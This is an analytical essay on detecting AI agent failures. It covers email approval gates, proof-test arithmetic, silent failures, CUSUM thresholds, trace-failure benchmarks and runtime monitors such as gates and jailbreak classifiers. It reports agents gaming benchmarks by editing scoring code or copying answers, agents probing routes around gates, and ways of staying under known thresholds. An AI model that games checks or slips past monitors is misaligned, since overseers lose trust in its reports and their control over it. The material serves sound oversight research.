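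*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses deceptive alignment, where a model has learned to trick its human reviewers, as an example of a failure mode. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the chance of detection as "Extremely Low". These ratings seem right, but they don't identify which records an auditor should check. A detection signature replaces the score with a rule that someone can run and test. If nobody can write such a rule, the entry should read "no known signature", and the firm must instead limit what the agent can do.

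### Seven steps for a bypassed gate

1. Name the failure mode narrowly enough that a tester could cause it. Here it is "an email from the agent reaches the mail gateway without passing through the gate".
2. State what the failure changes in the records. The gateway logs a delivery, but the authorization server has no approval with the same recipient and attachment fingerprint.
3. Write the rule and the threshold. One delivery without a matching approval in the hour before raises an alarm.
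4. Set a time limit and a false-alarm budget. A program compares the two logs every five minutes and allows five more minutes for late entries, so the alarm comes within ten minutes. Staff will accept one false alarm a week.
5. Name the response and the person responsible. The gateway suspends the agent's mail account, and the engineer on duty decides when to restore it.
6. Write down the blind spots. The rule misses messages that the agent posts through a chat service, and it misses emails with a forged approval.
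7. Plant the fault. A tester opens a route around the gate, sends an email to an outside mailbox that the firm owns, and times the alarm.

The false-alarm budget determines how much testing the rule needs. If the firm's agents send 2,000 external emails a day, five days a week, a budget of one false alarm a week allows a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rule meets this rate takes about 30,000 harmless emails without a false alarm. The firm could collect these in three weeks by running the rule on live traffic with the response switched off.

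The same steps give quite different signatures for two other failure modes of the gate.

| | The gate is bypassed | The gate is down but reports itself healthy | The approver approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the records | A delivery has no matching approval | Test drafts are missing from the approval queue, while the status page shows "OK" | Planted drafts have approvals |
| Rule and threshold | One unmatched delivery | One test draft reaches its mailbox, or two in a row miss the queue | Three approvals in a batch of ten planted drafts |
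| Time limit | 10 minutes | 21 minutes | 3 weeks |
| False-alarm budget | One a week | One a year | Three a year across 20 reviewers |
| Response | Suspend the agent's mail account | Stop all external email from agents | Add a second reviewer and reread recent approvals |
| Blind spots | Other channels, forged approvals | Faults that affect only some real drafts | Reviewers who recognise planted drafts |
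| Planted fault | An email sent around the gate | A stopped approval server behind a working status page | The planted drafts themselves |

For the second failure mode, a program submits a test draft every ten minutes, addressed to a mailbox that the firm owns. The draft should appear in the approval queue within a minute and stay there. Suppose one test in 1,000 misses the queue for a harmless reason, such as a slow network. At 144 tests a day, an alarm on every miss would cause about one false alarm a week. Requiring two misses in a row would reduce this to one in 19 years if the misses were independent. They usually aren't, because a network fault that delays one test often delays the next, so it is more cautious to plan for one false alarm a year. Under this rule, if the gate fails just after a test, the alarm goes off 21 minutes later.

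For the third failure mode, an approval rate of 100% isn't a usable signature. If only one draft in 1,000 is bad, a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything too. Very fast approvals are a better clue, though a reviewer can leave a draft open while drinking coffee. Planted drafts avoid both problems. (The gateway must recognise them and stop any that a reviewer approves.)

The threshold of three in ten comes from the binomial distribution. A good reviewer who misses 5% of bad drafts will approve three or more of ten about 1.2% of the time. If each of 20 reviewers gets two planted drafts a week, that makes two or three false alarms a year. A reviewer who misses half of the bad drafts will set off the alarm in 95% of batches. A reviewer who starts approving everything will set it off within five planted drafts, even if they start partway through a batch.

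### Planting the fault in the system, not in the log

A planted fault is a useful test only if it produces the intended failure. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications and defined an expected signal for each type. The signal for a loop was at least three calls to the same tool with the same input. For an oversized response, it was an output more than 1.3 times as large as in a fault-free run. A program then compared each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same task to check for the signal. When the signal was missing, they repaired the planting method and kept the case.

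This check also exposed a weak signature. The researchers delayed messages between agents by about 15 seconds, but the measured difference from the fault-free run ranged from −3 to +26 seconds because the receiving agent's working time varied. Any fixed threshold for this difference would miss some of these faults.

The expected signal of a bypassed guardrail was a "pass" verdict on a request that the policy forbids. In the trace, this verdict looks like an ordinary approval to anyone who doesn't already know that the policy forbids the request. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested almost never detected it. The email signature avoids this problem because it compares deliveries with approvals from another server and doesn't depend on the gate's own verdict.

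Adding a fake unmatched delivery to the log is much easier than breaking the gate, but it tests only whether the comparison program works, not whether the gateway records a real bypass. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) acknowledges this limit. In one of its studies, a simulator wrote the failure patterns directly into the data without running a language model, so the paper bases no deployment claim on the result. The simulated detector, which called a second model to judge only the suspicious steps, recovered 82% of the detections that judging every step would give. This fell to 43% when the simulation included the judge's measured error rates.

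The number of planted faults matters too. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that detectors for seven failure modes made no errors on 21 control runs with known outcomes. That is an average of three runs per mode, and a detector that misses a third of failures would still catch three in a row about 30% of the time. The study has better evidence that its planted hazards were specific, since three of the failure modes never occurred in runs with a different hazard and a fourth mode occurred in under 1% of such runs.

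### Diagnostic coverage and proof tests

Industrial safety engineers have long faced the firm's question of how often to test a safeguard like the gate. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), with stricter requirements at higher levels. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect while the system runs. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) notes that the standard calls for some diagnostic coverage from SIL 2 upward. A proof test is a periodic test for failures that the automatic checks miss.

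Suppose the gate suffers 0.001 dangerous failures a day, or about one every three years, and its automatic checks detect 90% of them. The undetected failure rate $\lambda$ is then 0.0001 a day. With a proof test every $T$ days, an undetected failure begins on average halfway between two tests and lasts $T/2$ days. The share of time for which the gate is unavailable without anyone knowing is therefore about

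$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

Testing every 30 days gives 0.15%, or about 13 hours a year. Testing once a year gives 1.8%, or nearly a week.

This assumes that the proof test finds every hidden failure. If a monthly test finds only 80% of them, the other 20% stay until someone replaces the gate. Over five years, these add $0.2 \times 0.0001 \times 1825/2$, or 1.8%, to the gate's average unavailability, so an incomplete monthly test leaves the gate unavailable for slightly longer than a complete yearly one. Widening the test would help much more than running it weekly.

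The arithmetic transfers only partly to AI systems, because it assumes that failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, as they roughly do in electronic parts. Faults in software and models are mostly systematic, meaning they come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions do. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki use a second processor to protect against random faults in the first, but require software developed in a different way to protect against a design fault that reappears in every implementation. If the firm runs two copies of the email gate on separate servers, it is protected when one server breaks, but not against a bug in the gate, because both copies contain it.

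Suppose an update makes the gate ignore emails with more than ten recipients. A monthly test with one recipient will never detect the fault. So the firm should run a varied set of tests on a regular schedule and after every change to the model, prompt, configuration or code. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked email may also find an unguarded route, and an attacker may wait for an outage. In either case, far more than 0.15% of the emails that matter could leave while the gate is down.

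### Components that fail while reporting success

A failure is silent when the component that failed gives no sign of it. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on an early-stage AI system for financial audits. One component was supposed to compare related documents, but it received none because of a wiring defect and still reported "pass" every time.

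A component can report itself healthy when it isn't working, because the report usually means only that the code ran without an error. The document checker finds no discrepancies if it compares no documents. The email gate's status page may show "OK" because its web server is running, even though the part that holds drafts has stopped. Reporting the work done fixes this. For example, the document checker could report how many documents it compared and treat zero as a failure.

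Boston and colleagues tested the audit system's monitoring by planting one error in each of 100 document bundles, and the monitors' findings were indistinguishable from those on clean versions. The system applied an invoice template to every type of document, which produced about 46 findings per run whether or not there was an error. Of the 243 findings rated critical, 220 came from hidden files that a simulator had included in the expected document count. This alert appeared once in every run, so it couldn't distinguish one run from another.

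A heartbeat is a signal that a component sends at regular intervals, so that a missing signal raises an alarm. A plain heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. The gate's heartbeat should therefore include the result of the latest test draft, with a fresh random number so that an old result can't pass as new. The program that listens for the heartbeat should run on another machine. Because the listener can also fail silently, a tester should occasionally withhold a heartbeat to check that the alarm goes off and that someone responds.

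### Deviations that stay under each threshold

Some failures are silent because they are gradual. Suppose the firm raises an alarm when the office agent reads 20 or more customer records in a day that its tasks didn't need. An agent that reads 19 every day will never trip it. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over time:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's count and $k$ is the amount the firm considers normal. If $k$ is 5 and the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 50, an agent that reads 19 unneeded records a day adds 14 to the sum each day and sets off the alarm on the fourth day. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) compared CUSUM with other triggers on network-intrusion data. CUSUM fired on 2.4% of the data, and a plain threshold fired on 10%. The test didn't include slow drift,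 so it is evidence that CUSUM can raise fewer alarms, but not that it catches gradual failures in practice.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) makes the far stronger claim that silent failures are inevitable in agents without outside controls. Drawing on more than 40,000 trials, it describes plausible and useful patterns in which small deviations accumulate below every alarm threshold and the failing component reports that it is operational. It also recommends protecting irreversible actions with a program that blocks them, because an agent may lose track of a rule in its instructions. The patterns and the recommendation don't depend on the paper's main theory, which is much less convincing.

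The theory is that disorder $S$ grows exponentially with the number of interaction rounds, as $S(t) = S_0 e^{\alpha t}$. But Liu defines $S$ as a weighted average of three error measures that each run from 0 to 1, so it can't keep growing exponentially. For the unprotected condition, the text gives $\alpha$ as 0.0046, which means disorder doubles every 150 rounds, while a chart gives it as 0.040, which means disorder doubles every 17. The theory also predicts more disorder in more complex systems, but in one set of tests, data corruption fell from 34% with two simultaneous workers to 7% with ten.

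The paper also argues that failures which recur under identical conditions can't be bugs, but ordinary bugs also recur under identical conditions. Because it studies only failures that give no error signal, the failing components were bound to report no errors. The protective system that scores 100% in many of the tests is the author's own. The trials show information loss in chains of agents and corruption when programs write to the same files without protection, but they don't establish a law of growing disorder.

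### Whether a failure can be tested at all

Xue, Wang and Wang (2026), in *JTA*, propose three criteria that are useful to check before writing a rule. Controllability is whether a tester can produce the failure on demand. Observability is whether the records contain the facts needed for a verdict. Isolability is whether those facts separate the possible causes. For each criterion, they compare what the system under test offers with what the test equipment can do and take the lower rating, because excellent test equipment can't make up for a missing log field.

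The researchers apply the three criteria to ArduPilot, open-source software that flies drones. A lost radio link meets their minimum on all three. A lost heartbeat from the ground station fails on isolability, because a tester can easily trigger it but can't tell from the logs whether the timeout was real or came from a fault in the test tool. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment of ArduPilot's code and test tools, and ran no tests to check them.

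The email gate has a similar isolability problem. An unmatched delivery could mean that the agent bypassed the gate, that the authorization server lost a record, or that a person used the agent's mail account. Numbering the approvals would reveal a lost record, and separate credentials for people and agents would show whether a person sent the email. Without these measures, the alarm is still correct, but the engineer on duty doesn't know what to fix.

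*Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for a working system in which AI agents help maintain software through tickets in Jira, a task tracker. An agent claims a ticket by moving it to "In Progress", so if the agent crashes, the ticket stays there. A monitor raises a warning after 4 hours and a critical alert after 10. It also flags tickets that have waited 48 hours for a person. The thresholds seem sensible, since coding agents are allowed to run for at most two hours. The monitor runs every two hours, so a warning can come up to six hours after an agent claims a ticket.

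The analysis lists a severity, a detection mechanism and a recovery action for each of 19 failure modes, but no detection rating or measured sensitivity. It includes false alarms from the monitor but not the monitor stopping, which would disable several other signatures at once. Calboreanu acknowledges that nobody has tested the ticket lock with agents competing for the same ticket, or the offline mode in a real Jira outage. Routine notices about software dependencies caused 65 of 82 nightly runs to be labelled "DEGRADED". Calboreanu defends this as transparency, but a label that appears about four nights in five is unlikely to alert anyone to a real fault.

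*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which a worker agent may claim that a task is finished, but a separate verifier that can't change the work decides whether to accept the claim. A table in the paper lists the control for each of five failure modes, the evidence for that control and the evidence still missing. Every such table should include a column for missing evidence. The entry for recovery notes that no real rollback has occurred, so nobody knows whether rollback works.

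They also kept a second, experimental checker from blocking anything. In a trial where its verdicts had no effect, only 2 of its 518 verdicts to block were correct, which would have exceeded any reasonable limit on false alarms. The main verifier recorded 1,791 successes in 1,800 checks, but Nguyen and Tran warn against reading this as a success rate for tasks. Nearly 98% of the records came from a single source, and only 17 came from production use.

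### When detection has to be immediate

Monitoring every action in real time can cost about as much as running the agent, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from companies, universities and civil society. The report gives three criteria for deciding when the cost is justified: stakes, or how serious the consequences of a failure could be; reversibility, or how easily someone can undo the action; and affordances, or what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

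The office agent scores high on two of these because it handles personal data and sends communications, which Partnership on AI lists as irreversible. Its score on affordances depends on its design, since an agent with two fixed tools has fewer ways to fail than one that can find and combine new ones. A weekly review would probably be enough for an agent that only summarises documents in a sandbox. The criteria come with examples but no cut-offs, so two firms could classify the same agent differently.

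Because a delivered email can't be recalled, an alarm from the bypass signature ten minutes after delivery protects only the next recipient. The firm should therefore configure the gateway to refuse any email without a valid approval and use the signature to detect any that get through.

### Unknown failures and published thresholds

Fixed signatures can catch more failures when they describe an effect rather than a cause. The signature "a delivery without an approval" covers every route through the gateway, including routes nobody has imagined, while a signature for a particular trick for getting around the gate catches only that trick. Signatures that describe effects still miss any effect nobody listed, such as customer data in a calendar invitation. To catch those, the firm needs anomaly detection and people who read some of the traces, and it should add a signature for each new failure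 they find.

Another objection is that publishing a threshold invites behaviour that stays just beneath it. A threshold of one prevents this, because a single unmatched delivery triggers it. Under the CUSUM rule, however, an agent, or a person directing it, that knows $k$ is 5 can read five unneeded records a day, or 1,825 a year, without ever being detected. Keeping the number secret would make this harder, but then a customer couldn't judge the mechanism. If the rule is public, the customer at least knows how much can go undetected and can demand a lower limit.

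Planted drafts need some secrecy to work. The firm can publish how many it uses and how many a reviewer may miss, but keep their contents and dates private until afterwards. Someone outside the firm should choose the dates, since a firm that knows them can assign its most careful reviewers to those days.

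## Experiments on finding failures in agent traces

To measure how well a detection signature works, researchers need traces with known mistakes. They can have people label the mistakes in finished traces, or they can plant faults and record them. Several groups have published datasets of both kinds since 2025. Flaws in some of these datasets change the scores as much as the choice of detector does.

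### Traces labelled by people

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which lists 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail, such as repeating a step, withholding information or wrongly confirming a bad result. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version in which expert annotators studied five agent frameworks on 150 tasks. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the dataset later grew to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. Language models now produce some of the labels. Other teams have adopted the list. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), for example, uses it to sort the failures of the researchers' own agents.

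Liu reports that 41.77% of the failures in MAST were specification problems, 36.94% were breakdowns between agents and 21.30% were failures to check the work properly. These are shares of the failures found, so a firm can't use them to estimate how often its own agents will fail. Some failure modes are much easier to turn into signatures than others. A program can count repeated steps, but to detect withheld information it would have to determine what information one agent had and what another needed.

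*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy focused on how agents communicate. The taxonomy is based only on runs that ended in a wrong answer. The same communication failures may also be common in runs that reach the right answer, so anyone who builds a signature from it still has to measure the signature's false-positive rate on those runs.

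Two other datasets from 2025, TRAIL and Who&When, record where the mistakes are in a trace. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both. For TRAIL, people marked 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace. For Who&When, people read traces from 184 failed tasks and named the agent responsible and the one decisive step. If a typical failed run contains several errors, choosing the decisive one is partly a matter of judgment, and a detector that flags a different real error gets no credit. Annotators disagree even on simpler labels. For AgentProcessBench, a 2026 dataset, they agreed 89.1% of the time on whether a step was correct, neutral or incorrect.

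Labelling traces by hand is slow, so newer datasets rely more on faults introduced on purpose. Who&When Pro, from 2026, has 12,326 traces with such faults.

### Evidence before, during and after a run

CatchBench is the broadest of these experiments. Zhao and colleagues scored 72 detection methods, including rule scanners, statistical detectors and eleven language models acting as judges. The methods had access to one of three kinds of evidence: an agent's declared configuration before a run, the partial trace during it, or the finished trace afterwards. Nian and colleagues note in *Auditable Agents* that before a run, an inspector can read the code and configuration but can't see what the agent will do.

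SWE-Gym contains runs in which agents try to fix software bugs. In tau-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop. Top-1 is the share of failed runs in which a method's first choice is the step that people labelled decisive.

| Evidence | Question | Cases | Metric | Trivial baseline | Range of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Which permissions does the task not need? | 1,187 configurations | F1 | 0.601 | 0.020–0.695 |
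| During | Will the run fail? | 376 SWE-Gym runs | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.534–0.818 |
| During | Will the run fail? | 660 tau-bench runs | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.541–0.645 |
| After | Did the run fail? | 376 SWE-Gym runs | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.319–0.850 |
| After | Did the run fail? | 660 tau-bench runs | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.490–0.665 |
| After | Which step was decisive? | 126 Who&When runs | Top-1 | 0.119 | 0.048–0.452 |

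The table's scores for auditing before a run (0.695) and locating a failure afterwards (0.452) don't show which works better, because the questions, cases and labels differ. The baselines differ too. The 0.695 is only 0.094 above the score of a rule that flags everything, whereas the 0.452 is nearly four times the score of random guessing. The only fair comparison of evidence is within the "during" tests, where Zhao and colleagues gave the same methods 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the same traces.

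### Checking permissions before a run

A rule that flags every permission has perfect sensitivity, and its precision equals the share $p$ of permissions that really are unnecessary. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

With $p$ at 43%, this gives the baseline of 0.601. The rule scanner improves on this modestly, scoring 0.654, as precision rises to 51% and sensitivity falls to 91%. A language-model judge did slightly better than the scanner, scoring 0.695 against 0.648 on the 1,182 configurations that both assessed. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.021 to 0.074.

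That judge had no part in making the labels. For three of the six data sources, two other models made them, and a permission was labeled unnecessary only if both models flagged it. Each model had therefore flagged every permission on the final list, so its sensitivity was automatically perfect. On 656 of these configurations, the two models scored 0.824 and 0.955, compared with 0.703 for the outside judge. Their agreement also doesn't prove that a label is right, because models can share the same errors.

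A rule could score perfectly on one source using only the order of declarations, because the program that compiled the source always listed the tool the user needed first and the attacker's tools after it. Keeping the first tool and flagging the rest found all 510 unnecessary tools in 340 configurations with no false alarms. The judge scored 0.990 on the same source, but that score doesn't show whether the judge assessed the permissions or relied on the order of the tools.

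Zhao and colleagues also found a fault in their scoring program. It had discarded five of the judge's 1,187 replies because some permission names didn't match exactly, for instance because of an extra space, and counted them as flagging nothing. One of the five concerned a server with 622 permissions. As a result, the judge scored only 0.659 in an earlier version of the benchmark and seemed no better than the rules. Excluding the five configurations raised its score to 0.695.

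### Run length as a hidden clue

On SWE-Gym, failed runs tend to be shorter, so a detector can score well from run length alone, without finding any errors. To test whether a run's structure adds information, Zhao and colleagues compared detectors that used only its size with detectors that also used dependencies, meaning which earlier steps each step relied on. They made this comparison first with a model in which risk changes linearly with size, then with one that allows a flexible curve.

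| What the detector uses (finished traces) | SWE-Gym ROC-AUC | tau-bench ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Size, straight line | 0.655 | 0.616 |
| Size, straight line, plus dependencies | 0.803 | 0.662 |
| Size, flexible curve | 0.824 | 0.629 |
| Size, flexible curve, plus dependencies | 0.818 | 0.674 |

On SWE-Gym, dependency features seem to add a lot when a straight line is used to control for run size, but the gain disappears with a curve. The straight line describes the relation between size and failure poorly, and the dependency features had been making up for that. Measuring the length of a run therefore works about as well on SWE-Gym as mapping its structure. On tau-bench, a gain of 0.045 remains with the curve, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.083. Zhao and colleagues added the curve after seeing the first results, so they call the comparison exploratory.

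Length also complicates the results on early warning. The best conventional detector scored 0.813 on SWE-Gym after seeing a quarter of each trace, nearly as high as the 0.819 it scored after seeing all of it. But the size of the excerpt reveals the run's final length, which a live monitor wouldn't know. For example, a quarter of a 100-step run is 25 steps, while a quarter of a 40-step run is 10. The flexible curve for size alone scores 0.794 with a quarter of the trace. Zhao and colleagues warn that their result does not establish a usable alarm during a run. A fairer test would cut every trace after the same number of steps.

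Zhao and colleagues set a minimum score of 0.70 for a warning. On tau-bench, no method reached it at any point in the run. The best score was 0.642 after a quarter of the trace and 0.665 at the end.

Base rates limit the SWE-Gym results too. Half the runs in the test are failures, but they were drawn from data in which agents failed 92% of the time. Suppose 80% of a detector's alarms are correct on the balanced test. On the original data, 98% of its alarms would be correct, but at a firm where one run in twenty fails, only 17% would be.

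The highest score in the SWE-Gym test, 0.850, was partly luck. It came from a single run by Zhao and colleagues of GAAN, a detector that learns from a random starting point. Over twenty random starts, GAAN averaged 0.774, with a standard deviation of 0.091. Another detector of this type averaged 0.631 with a standard deviation of 0.164, so retraining could take it from fairly good to worse than chance. A graph network trained on labelled failures averaged 0.824 and varied by only 0.007. Operators should report a randomly initialised detector's average score over many starts.

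### Finding the step that went wrong

Knowing where a run failed is much more useful to an investigator than knowing only that it failed. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven judges, naming the labelled step in 45.2% of the 126 failed runs. The best method without a language model scored 21.1%, and random guessing scored 11.9%. The top eight judges scored between 33.3% and 45.2%. With so few runs, the intervals for GPT-5.5's lead over each of the next three judges include zero.

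Newer models have improved on this only a little, if at all. In repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. With three guesses, they found the labelled step in 76% to 79% of runs. Three random guesses would succeed about 35% of the time, because the median run has only ten steps. These models could give an investigator a useful shortlist, but their first guess is a poor basis for assigning blame because it is wrong about half the time.

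The same model can also change its answer when a test is repeated. When Zhao and colleagues reran a test over the same connection, Claude Opus 5 named a different step in 9 of the 126 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 6. The way of asking also affects some models' results. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 34.9% to 12.7% when it had to narrow down the failure's location by repeatedly choosing one half of the trace.

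These scores may understate what the judges can do. To keep the prompts short, Zhao and colleagues limited each step to 1,500 characters, which removed text from 268 of the 1,099 steps, in 108 of the 126 runs. If the decisive mistake was in the missing text, the judge had to infer it from the rest.

### Five requirements for a planted fault

Because labelled failures are scarce, Zhao and colleagues also planted two kinds of fault in recorded runs. In one, a step relies on an outdated version of a file. In the other, a step loses information it needed. They set five requirements that such faults must meet before the results count as evidence. The requirements apply equally well to a firm validating a signature, such as the one for emails that bypass an approval gate.

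| Requirement | What can go wrong without it | For planted emails |
|---|---|---|
| The fault matches a documented failure mode | The test covers a failure that doesn't occur in practice | An engineer can name a route by which an email could skip the gate |
| No trace of the planting method gives the fault away | The detector recognises the test instead of the failure | The emails don't all go to the same test domain |
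| Faulty and clean cases are otherwise alike | Length, timing or topic reveals the answer | The emails have ordinary lengths, recipients and sending times |
| The labels don't depend on the detector | The detector partly grades itself | The tester's own list records which emails skipped the gate |
| People confirm that the fault is real | The change may have been harmless | Someone checks that an unapproved email actually arrived |

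The faults that Zhao and colleagues planted themselves did not meet the standard. In their first set, the edits broke a pattern that every unedited trace follows, and a rule that checked only for this break found all 188 faults. For a second set, they changed a value inside a real tool call and rebuilt the links between steps, which removed the break. But they found only 16 places, in 6 of 660 runs, where they could plant an outdated value, and they judged the first three requirements undetermined for this set. Both sets met the requirement for independent labels, but neither has yet had the human check. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not count the results from either set as evidence.

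The hardest requirement to satisfy is that planted faults carry no traces of the planting method, because a tester can rule out only the shortcuts that someone thought to try. A good first check is to run detectors that use only the order of the items, only their length or only their format. If one of these scores well, the test needs to be fixed before anyone tries a better detector. Requiring faults to match a documented failure mode also has a drawback, because it excludes failures that nobody has seen yet.

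### Recovering authorship without a log

Sometimes the trace is missing altogether, for example because an employee has pasted an agent's answer into a report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested the method of hiding a signal in each agent's text, which they call implicit execution tracing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities with which its model chooses tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its output. An auditor who has the keys then takes four steps:

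1. For each token $j$ and each agent $a$, compute a score $x_j(a)$ for how well the token fits that agent's key.
2. Average the scores over a window of $w$ tokens, because a single token says very little:

$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

3. Look for places where the leading agent's margin over the runner-up shifts, using a cumulative sum.
4. Assign each stretch of text between two such places to the agent with the highest score.

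The method depends on every agent applying its key, so it can't identify an agent whose operator has switched the key off. It recovers only the order in which contributions appear in the text, so an agent that secretly instructed another but wrote nothing itself will not show up.

In one experiment, Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts, used the hidden signals to restore them, and then tried to identify which agent had caused each failure. Without the original names, the method led to the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of failures. This rate doesn't measure how much text was attributed correctly, because it also reflects mistakes about who was to blame, which judges often make even with the full trace. The signals help when names are missing, but they don't replace a log.

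### Reading the logs behind a benchmark score

Most agent benchmarks record whether each task passed or failed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that the total, which many people treat as evidence that an agent is capable and safe, is not credible unless someone has read the logs. The total may misstate what the agent can do, the agent's abilities may not carry over to real work, and the agent may have taken a dangerous action on the way to a correct result.

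In the collected examples, some agents inflated their scores by finding the answers to security challenges on blogs, copying a bug fix from the project's later history, or changing the scoring code to report success. A scoring bug in one benchmark had the opposite effect, leading to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Software project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench. Customer-service agents charged or refunded more than double the correct amount.

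An agent's score can leave out many changes in its behaviour. In a study that Zhao and colleagues cite, researchers ran agents on 49 software tasks with and without an added skill. They found 522 differences in behaviour between the two sets of traces, but the pass rate differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

Kirgis and colleagues' main case is the airline part of tau-bench. They tested 13 models on it and measured pass^5, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a pass^5 of only 33%. After reading the logs, they concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

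Part of this rise comes from how the researchers searched for flawed tasks. They began with tasks that agents almost never completed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. (The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the excluded half.) The search was less likely to find flawed tasks that agents often passed. The researchers checked each task by hand, so the flaws seem well established, but the doubling is a less certain measure of the models' ability.

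The flaws may also affect CatchBench, which uses four models' runs on the same 50 airline tasks. If its copy has the same 25 flawed tasks, about 100 of its 660 tau-bench runs may have unreliable labels. This could partly explain why detectors did so poorly there, since no detector can predict an arbitrary grade.

In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are old, but an airline choosing between two current ones could run the same check.

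Kirgis and colleagues argue that even careful benchmark designers need to read logs, because they can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also reject the objection that only results matter and an unexpected shortcut therefore counts as success. A benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, they argue, and a shortcut through the scoring code won't exist there. Both arguments seem right, though they show only that someone should read logs, not that every score requires reading them.

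A harder objection is that nobody can read millions of tokens by hand, so language models will do most of the reading and make errors of their own. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than completing a long task. The Who&When results give some reason for caution, since finding the decisive step is also a reading task and the best models fail at it about half the time. But that task is open-ended and accepts only one answer. A question such as "Did the agent issue a refund that the policy forbids?" is narrower, and a person can check the answer quickly. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that make log-analysis tools, so they have a stake in the practice, but anyone with the traces can check the flawed tasks.

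The recommended procedure is similar to validating a detection signature. An analyst decides what the analysis should establish, checks that the log contains the necessary parts, writes precise instructions for the model that will read it, and compares the model's labels with human labels on traces that were not used to write the instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives a worked example using Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, in which analysts read the logs to check whether the evaluation itself had worked.

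How much error is acceptable depends on the purpose. If the analyst is looking for a rare event, such as an agent deleting a database, people can check every alarm by hand, so the instructions should favour false alarms over misses. An analyst who wants to know whether a behaviour causes agents to fail needs to limit both, because either can bias the estimate.

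## Experiments on gates, classifiers, probes and reasoning monitors

A detector that analyzes finished traces can't stop the failures it finds. Gates, classifiers, probes and reasoning monitors work while the model is running, and each uses a different input.

| Mechanism | What it reads | When it raises an alarm | What an outsider needs to repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | A tool call, before it runs | The call matches a risk pattern or breaks a policy | The gate's software, policies and test calls |
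| Classifier | The user's prompt and the model's reply | A score for harmful content passes a threshold | The classifier and a sample of real traffic |
| Probe | Numbers inside the model | A weighted sum of the numbers passes a threshold | The model's internal activations |
| Reasoning monitor | The text a model writes before it answers, sometimes with its actions | A second model judges the text suspicious | The unedited reasoning and the monitor |

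### Gates on tool calls

The Aegis firewall, as Nian and colleagues describe it, extracts all the text in a tool call, scans it for signs of risk and checks it against the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

Aegis blocked 48 curated attacks across seven categories, including data theft and instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. This result is still consistent with a miss rate of about 6%.

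The false-positive rate of 1.2% is based on only six flagged calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. Even at 1.2%, an agent that makes 50 calls per task would hit at least one false alarm in about 45% of its tasks, assuming the errors are independent. The harmless calls were routine ones, such as database lookups and file reads, so a firm whose agents often delete records should measure the rate on its own calls.

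Aegis added at most 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of 1,000 consecutive calls, a small delay compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. The measurement excludes the time a person takes to review a held call, which would usually be far longer.

A gate with fixed rules is the easiest of the four mechanisms to retest, because the same call should always get the same decision. A customer who has the software can rerun the vendor's attacks and add some that the vendor has never seen.

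### Classifiers that read the conversation

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get help that a model would normally refuse to give. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise jailbreaks, mainly those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

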